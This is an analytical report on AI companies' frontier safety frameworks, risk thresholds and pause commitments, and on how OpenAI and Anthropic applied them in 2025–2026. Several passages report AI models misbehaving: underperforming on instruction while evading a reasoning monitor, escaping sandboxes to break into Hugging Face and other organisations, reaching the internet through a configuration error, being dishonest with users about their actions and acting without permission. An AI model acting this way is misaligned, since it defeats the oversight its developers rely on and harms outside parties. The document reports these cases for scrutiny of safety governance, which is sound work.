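### Why the scores are so low

Most frameworks are weakest on how much risk the company will accept. In other industries, a risk tolerance combines severity and probability, such as no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a hundred people. None of the twelve frameworks has a tolerance of this kind. OpenAI comes closer than most, because it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept, so if outsiders estimated the chance at 1%, they could not tell whether OpenAI had exceeded its own limit. Google DeepMind's thresholds mark a "heightened risk of severe harm", but the company defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". All twelve companies score below 25%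 on this part.

The Seoul signatories agreed to define intolerable risk, explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples. Meta comes closest to doing this. It lists catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, and describes how a model might cause them.

Many promises also leave the company free to do nothing. Google DeepMind's safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", and G42 seeks outside advice on its safeguards "as deemed appropriate". Stelling and colleagues scored "we may consider" lower than "we will" because nobody can show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Companies can also leave decisions about risk to their own leaders. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can accept any risk that remains after safeguards.

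Companies often promise to develop a safeguard later instead of naming it in advance. The version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored describes existing protections in detail, but it gives mostly general outcomes for the next level up and no safeguard targets for the level after that. No company's framework sets a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Commitments are least specific for loss of control, where the median score for safeguards is 6%. Companies mostly describe research they hope to do on this risk. That is honest, since no one has solved the problem, but it gives outsiders nothing to check. Companies are far more specific when they can use methods from an older field. Amazon, for example, spends nearly three pages on information security and names its encryption standards.

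Finally, several companies measure their own risk against their competitors'. Meta's thresholds apply when a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Suppose one company releases a model with poor safeguards that can help a novice make a known pathogen, and a second company then builds a model with the same ability. The second model isn't unique, so under wording like Meta's it may need weaker safeguards, even though there are now two such models. If every company followed this rule, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, defends flexible standards on the grounds that a company with fixed ones could lose out to less careful rivals, which is much the same reason Anthropic gives for refusing to act alone.

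### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company with careful staff and a thin policy would score lower than a careless company with a polished one. xAI, for example, had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The researchers also gave credit for having a process without judging its quality, so a company could set a clear threshold far too high and still score well.

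The rankings also depend on what the assessors count. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a website that covers more of what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, also puts Google DeepMind ahead. For the index's indicator on the frameworks' risk analysis, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reached a similar verdict on Anthropic to SaferAI's, noting that the company had not explained how it defined its thresholds and had admitted to being "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

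Anthropic's leading score is also out of date. It is for version 2.2 of the company's policy, which got full marks for testing intervals that Anthropic has since dropped.

### Are vague policies just early drafts?

Holden Karnofsky, who set out the case for such policies in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, has defended vague ones. He argues that companies should publish early and revise as they learn, since the alternative is to have no policy while the science matures. (He later joined Anthropic, so he has a stake in the answer.)

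This is a reasonable defence of some of the gaps. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that a model will help cause a pandemic, so it is hard to blame a company for not stating one. On risk analysis, the best practices of all twelve companies combined would score only 39%, which suggests that the methods do not exist yet. But on governance, the combined score is 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Companies do not need new science to appoint a risk officer or a risk committee, yet the median score for having an executive risk officer is 0%.

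Seven of the twelve companies had issued a second labelled version of their policy by September 2026. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia had not. Zhu compared the seven companies' successive versions line by line, in twelve pairs, and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a promise covers, when it applies or how firmly it binds. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a different document or to a section that only makes recommendations.

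That figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. With those included, there were about 250 new or stronger commitments and 230 weaker, deleted or relocated ones, so companies have been adding promises while loosening existing ones. Zhu also counted changes that made a promise stronger in one way and weaker in another as weakenings, but the share is still 70% without them. Anthropic's Claude models did the initial coding, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person coded the changes independently.

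Revisions to these policies differ a great deal between companies. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, strengthened 13, and weakened or removed 11. Google DeepMind's latest revision, version 3.1, also strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite added 26 commitments, strengthened 4, and weakened, removed or moved 56.

### Promises that became weaker

The best-known cases concern promises to stop training or releasing a model, but companies have loosened other commitments too.

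Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress compared with the rates of 2020–2024. Readers could at least have tried to check whether progress had doubled. Version 3.0, from September 2025, refers only to "historical rates", though the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". The new version also replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function". For the first time, it let the company consider how much its model adds to the risk from competitors' models when deciding on a release.

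OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The April 2025 version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's list of twelve changes does not mention this. OpenAI also dropped a dedicated programme for finding new categories of risk. Stelling and colleagues found such programmes missing across the industry. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, a change the company did announce.

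**Anthropic.** Anthropic explained its February 2026 policy rewrite at length, but Zhu judged that the explanation did not identify 27 of the 86 material changes. One of these changes dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, probably the list on which Anthropic had placed cyber operations. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it did not do so for this revision, its largest.

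**xAI.** The draft policy of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final policy, released in August, removed the thresholds and a commitment to have outsiders test the safeguards. It also says that xAI "may" notify law enforcement in certain cases, whereas the draft said that it would do so "immediately".

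Any one of these changes could be a sensible correction. A company may find that a number was wrong or that a promise got in the way of better safety work, and it may continue a practice that it no longer promises. Outsiders can judge this only if the company says what it changed and why. Zhu found that the companies' own accounts failed to fully identify 64% of material changes and did not indicate 30% in any way. The accounts failed to fully identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakened commitments, since the people who write a summary may be more interested in what is new.

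xAI has published no account of any of its four revisions. Some of them were small, but the one of June 2026 weakened, removed or moved 24 commitments. In Seoul the company had promised to explain such changes in public.

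## What did companies do when their models reached the thresholds?

An if-then commitment is tested when a model reaches the threshold, or when the developer can no longer show that it hasn't. Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, in both cases because of biological weapons risk. By September 2026, OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra, which it placed at the highest level of its framework.

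### Biology: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its ASL-3 standards, which it had never applied to a model before. It said it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed its lower biological threshold, defined as significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic had not concluded that the model had crossed it, but its policy at the time required it to treat such doubt as a crossing. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

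The ASL-3 standards cover both misuse and theft of the model's weights. To guard against misuse, Anthropic turned on classifiers that block answers about such weapons. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, so that stealing them would take longer and staff would have more time to notice. It then released the model to the public.

Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders who already had access to systems that process the weights. The change had some justification, because such people are very hard to stop. But when a company changes a standard a week before it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company changed the standard to fit the safeguards it already had.

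ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, was the first system OpenAI treated as reaching a threshold. It browses the web and carries out tasks on its own computer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but applied the High rating as a precaution.

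A High rating required OpenAI to have strong security controls and to put safeguards against misuse in place before release. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and added a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier identifies biological topics and a slower reasoning model decides what to block. OpenAI released the agent to paying customers on the day it announced the rating.

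It is hard to say whether these safeguards were enough, because OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how much protection is required. OpenAI calls its list of possible safeguards illustrative and decides for itself whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, approved of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

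### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High for cyberattack. The classification was again a precaution, as OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish. The safeguards included refusal training, automated monitoring and vetting for security professionals who wanted fuller use of the model. Paying users got the model immediately, but OpenAI held back access through its programming interface, which lets customers build the model into their own software.

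Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke OpenAI's own framework. At the High cyber level, the framework calls for safeguards against both people misusing the model and a misaligned model doing harm on its own initiative. The group said OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment, and had therefore also broken a new California law that requires large developers to follow their published safety policies.

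OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It judged from proxy tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it, but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

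The text supports the Midas Project on the main point. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the row for High cyber capability, but in the column that describes the possible harm. The column that lists safeguards has no such condition and requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment".

OpenAI could have made a better argument from an appendix to the framework. The appendix lets the company meet the misalignment standard by showing that a model cannot act autonomously, with tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. The requirement therefore still applies to a model with low autonomy, but OpenAI can satisfy it by demonstrating that low autonomy. Proxy tests might or might not have been enough to demonstrate this. The allegation is also slightly misdirected, because the disputed line concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI.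 If there was a breach, it was probably in that internal use and not in the public release.

OpenAI kept its earlier interpretation of when internal safeguards are needed. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the need for them to Astra's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously".

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic made the most restrictive release decision of the period, though not because of a capability threshold. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model only to a few dozen organisations for defensive work, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

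Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, so it required no particular safeguards against this danger. Anthropic said explicitly that the policy was not the reason for the restriction. The decision reflects well on the company's judgement, but it suggests a weakness in if-then commitments as a method, because Anthropic held back a model over a danger for which it had declined to set a threshold. Another company facing the same choice could decide otherwise without breaking any promise.

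### What "Critical" required of OpenAI

OpenAI did have a cyber threshold, and its framework is strictest at the upper level. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

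Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

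The framework needed that update because it describes safeguards for High models over several pages and has no equivalent for Critical ones. The halt is less strict than it may sound, because it ends once OpenAI has *specified* a standard, and nobody outside the company has to approve it.

It is not certain which edition was in force. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) describes a 29-page document, but the April 2025 version has 21 numbered pages. Any later edition probably kept the same threshold, because OpenAI's definition of the Critical cyber level in August and September 2026 matches the April 2025 wording almost exactly.

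### August 2026: OpenAI cannot rule it out

OpenAI decided on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and announced this the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection of the model's weights. It also began monitoring every application in which Astra acted as an agent, including during training.

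Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". The framework uses the word "halt", but OpenAI continued work that met the new requirements. The company also said from the start that it would eventually release the model, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted.

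A partial suspension was still defensible on 7 August because OpenAI had not yet found that the model was Critical. For a model that is only forecast to reach that level, OpenAI's framework calls for "extreme caution" and additional safeguards during development. The company's new controls were a serious attempt to provide them. Anthropic's old rule on unresolved doubt would have been stricter.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of workloads were still paused because of the suspension, and that the company was moving safety and alignment work to the secured systems first. (OpenAI had separately paused some training after the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part.) Under a new rule for the most serious alarms, the company also expected staff to pause the activity if they could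 not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

OpenAI announced its rewrite of the framework the same day, when it might already have had a model that fit the top level's description.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model turns known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. OpenAI gave this score little weight because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

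The system card gives the results of further tests. Irregular, an outside security company, ran two of those below.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software similar to that in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
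| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attacks with many steps, at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The most direct evidence came from experiments on a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of the browser's protective sandbox and could run its own code on the computer. The experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into higher privileges.

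Whether this meets the definition is debatable. One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra also solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. The framework lets OpenAI weigh all the evidence together, and on that basis the company seems to have chosen the more cautious of the ratings that Astra's results could support. A company trying to avoid its own rules could have cited Irregular's findings to rate the model High.

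The Critical rating makes it less clear that OpenAI met the halt requirement. Once OpenAI believed that Astra was Critical, it could continue development only if it had specified a Critical standard. It had introduced stricter controls, and on 28 August it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra after putting new requirements in place. Its announcement also said the safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from attacking hardened systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

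These are goals, and a standard would also include how OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI may have such a document internally, but it did not publish one or update the framework before Astra became Critical. The update was an expectation, not a firm promise, but without it outsiders had nothing to compare the safeguards with.

### The release of Astra

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. It called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed, but gave only a small group of testers access to its strongest cyber functions. It planned to extend that access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the released model as limited to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security.

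The restrictions make a large difference. Astra completed 2.4% of test requests to write a working demonstration of an exploit under the ordinary safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such demonstrations to find out which flaws are urgent. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

Those figures reflect several layers of safeguards. Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. Classifiers then check for dangerous content that gets past the model. Four outside companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company says it has put mitigations in place.

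The safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself are harder to assess. OpenAI planted targets in a simulated test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. Sol tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

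OpenAI also runs a monitor that reads Astra's written reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation. The monitor does not cover every product, and harm can occur before it intervenes. Astra is also better than Sol at evading such monitors. In a test of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI told both models to underperform and avoid detection. A monitor given only the written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's attempts but less than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none from either model.

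Astra was following instructions when it did this, and OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal long and complex reasoning. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted targets, and a monitor that saw both its actions and its reasoning caught every attack. Even so, these results weaken one of the safeguards on which the release depended. OpenAI also rated Astra below High for self-improvement partly because of its test scores, and a low score is less reassuring when a model can underperform unnoticed.

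OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The company followed its prescribed procedure: its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI made that judgement alone, against a standard it had not published.

### Did the policies work, or did they bend?

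OpenAI and Anthropic tended to rate their models cautiously, add safeguards, and then release them. All four models that they treated as having reached a threshold went to customers. No cyber threshold applied to Mythos Preview, the one model they withheld from general release.

On one reading, this is how if-then commitments are supposed to work, since they allow a release once the promised protections are in place. When test results were unclear, the companies repeatedly treated their models as having reached the thresholds, though they could have argued otherwise. For Astra, OpenAI accepted weeks of delay, heavy monitoring costs and restrictions on the product's most advanced cyber functions. Without the framework, OpenAI might still have done some of this, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it would have had no agreed point at which to start.

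The other reading is that companies relaxed their policies wherever those policies might have prevented a release. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before having to meet it. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI read the safeguards as depending on a condition that does not appear in the relevant column. With Astra, it replaced a halt with a partial suspension and developed the requirements as it went along. Each decision has a reasonable explanation, but they all favoured release. Precautionary ratings also add little burden when the safeguards are already built, as they were for ChatGPT agent.

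The first reading fits the biological cases better, because both companies did roughly what they had promised, apart from Anthropic's late change to its security standard. The second is more convincing for Astra, because OpenAI had said what it expected to do before it had a Critical model and then did not do it. A clearer test would be a company with a finished model whose safeguards would take many months to get ready, while a rival was about to release something similar. No company was in that position in these cases.

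## Did companies accept a duty to pause?

Since 2023, scientists have endorsed at least three different demands to stop AI development, and a company could accept one while rejecting the others.

The bluntest call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs were to stop immediately, whatever their own safety tests showed. The pause would not cover other AI research or systems already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed, and The Decoder reported that three DeepMind researchers did too. No leading lab agreed to the pause.

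In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reprints the text. Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao signed. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including some from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

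The *Science* paper, by some of the same scientists, called only for governments to be ready to halt development if a model showed worrying capabilities. A lab could therefore ignore the pause letter without rejecting any of the paper's recommendations.

### What companies promised

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the matching safety standard. It would pause training if it could not contain a model, because even an unreleased model could be stolen or could escape during internal use. If it could contain the model but could not prevent misuse, it would delay only the release.

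Anthropic also promised to define its tests for the next safety level, ASL-4, before training any model that needed ASL-3 protections, so a delay in defining the tests could have held up training. The company dropped this rule on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the rule added needless complexity because capability thresholds do not fall neatly into levels. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds at each upgrade.

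Anthropic used the pause to promote its scaling policy. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's own policy.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for a halt only after several other steps. If ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those measures failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until its security met the standard, but unfinished safeguards against misuse would not stop training. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

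OpenAI's clause covers fewer cases, because its framework calls for a halt to development only at the Critical level. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before release, so it would have to hold back a model without an adequate one.

### Exceptions for rivals

A company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful one. All three companies eventually allowed for this, but Anthropic at first mostly ruled out doing so. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, it said it would not count other companies' language models when judging how much risk its own added, because doing so could lead to a "race to the bottom".

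*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes how Anthropic widened an exception in its 2023 policy. The exception originally covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the second version, it also applied if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but said it would also press the US government to regulate.

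OpenAI added an exception for rivals in April 2025. In September 2025, Google DeepMind began to consider the risk from competitors' models when deciding whether to release a model.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no general promise to pause. The company promises to delay only in connection with "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. It will do so in two situations:

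- If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has the lead.
- If all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic builds a model of this kind and cannot yet show that it is safe. If a rival is six months behind, Anthropic might delay for a few months and then continue, even if it still has no convincing safety argument. If a careless rival is just as far along, Anthropic has not promised to delay. The scientists were worried about this kind of race in 2023.

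Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals were careless, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

In April 2026 Anthropic added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and the sentence remains in version 3.4. Anthropic described the addition as mostly a clarification. It constrains the company little, because Anthropic could consider a pause and still decide against it.

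Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that less careful rivals would otherwise take the lead, the same reason it gives for not adopting its industry-wide measures alone. It added that it would then lose its ability to do useful safety research, but acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

In its announcement, Anthropic also described what it had learned from trying to apply the old policy:

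- Tests often could not tell it whether a model had crossed a threshold. For biology it supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
- Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND describes its highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

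Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider all such commitments by AI labs worthless. He also relays the question of why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic can't.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the promise was never as firm as people thought. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it was making a commitment it could not later escape, and that Anthropic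 was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have required a very expensive upgrade or a halt.

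They still see a loss, because a company that pauses gives everyone else strong evidence that it takes the danger seriously, and this might have pushed others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release would have much less effect. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

The critics make a good argument about trust, and Anthropic is probably right that it could not have met the highest standards alone. But it could have retained a narrower promise, such as to stop whenever it lacked a safeguard it could build. The general promise had not visibly forced Anthropic to stop before the company withdrew it, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have honored it.

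### Are conditional halts "pauses done right"?

In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a post titled "RSPs are pauses done right". Eleven days later another writer published "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". GreaterWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies*, an index of the debate, lists both.

The case for conditional halts is that a fixed-length pause can run out before anyone has made AI safer, and it stops harmless work along with dangerous work. A conditional halt applies only to models that the developer cannot yet handle, and the developer knows what it must do to resume. Anthropic told the British government that under such a halt companies would solve safety problems "as a means of unlocking further scaling", and could use the models they had already secured to help. Companies can also agree to a conditional halt more easily,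 because it requires little of them on the day they sign.

That last advantage is also a weakness, because the company can develop AI as fast as it likes until a model reaches the threshold. The company also sets the threshold, runs the tests and can rewrite the policy. When the time comes to stop, it may have far more revenue at stake and rivals close behind, so stopping will be harder than at the start. Meanwhile, it can point to its promise to pause later when anyone asks it to stop now.

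Later events gave each side some support. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop the classifiers that block answers about biological weapons, and it met the ASL-3 standard in May 2025 without announcing a halt. The incentive seems to have worked for safeguards that Anthropic could develop by itself. But Anthropic dropped its promise to stop once it expected to need safeguards that it could not provide alone, which is when the promise would have mattered most.

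A defender could fairly reply that companies' promises were only meant as a stopgap until governments took over, and that governments didn't. But that defender would also be conceding that a company's own promise was not enough.

### What stopped work in 2026

Companies halted work several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI suspended some work on Astra under a written clause when it could not rule out the Critical level. The other halts had different causes.

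In July, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer.

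OpenAI gave two main reasons for slowing down: the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. The break-in did not trigger OpenAI's halt clause, which depends on what a model can do. The company said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The two-week pause was over by the time OpenAI announced it on 18 August. The large run restarted ten days later, but on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

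Anthropic at first claimed that its safety guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But in late July it had disclosed break-ins by its own models during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

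The timing suggests that the break-ins prompted both steps. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, and its promises to delay depend on what competitors do, so no clause appears to have required either step. The pause in the training environments was temporary, but it is unclear whether the external evaluations have resumed.

Another incident led OpenAI to stop again in September. It halted both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India reported 20 September at the time, which fits better with OpenAI's announcement of the pause later that month.

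According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. Before restarting, the company cut off internet access for frontier training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it fixed them, and it decided for itself that the defences were good enough.

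The fourth halt came in late September, when OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety and alignment tests, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

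These are faults in how the model behaves, whereas capability thresholds concern what a model can do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the decision was in the normal course of business, and the company said it was separate from the training pause. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

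| Halt | Apparent cause | Did a written clause require it? | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training, July–August | Break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence about Astra | Not for the break-in; the framework does cover Astra | Largely; main run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, training environments and external cyber evaluations, summer | Probably break-ins during evaluations | Apparently not | Training environments: paused for several weeks; evaluations: unclear |
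| OpenAI, training and evaluation, September | Research model reached the internet | Apparently not | Yes, on 1 October |
| OpenAI, release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI cited none in its public explanations | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

No court or regulator seems to have forced any of these halts. Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to stop further development of ChatGPT until third parties approved its guardrails, but only after OpenAI had announced its September pause. Bad publicity may have contributed, especially after the attack on Hugging Face, but outsiders can't separate its effect from that of the companies' own alarm.

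These halts suggest that companies will stop for a while when something has visibly gone wrong. That is useful, but the scientists wanted safeguards in place before anything went wrong. Because no clause set the terms of the halts, each company decided what to stop and when to start again.

### Requests to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking for a coordinated slowdown. Axios reported that by mid-August the frontier companies themselves had backed it. Axios also called "pacing" a milder term and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

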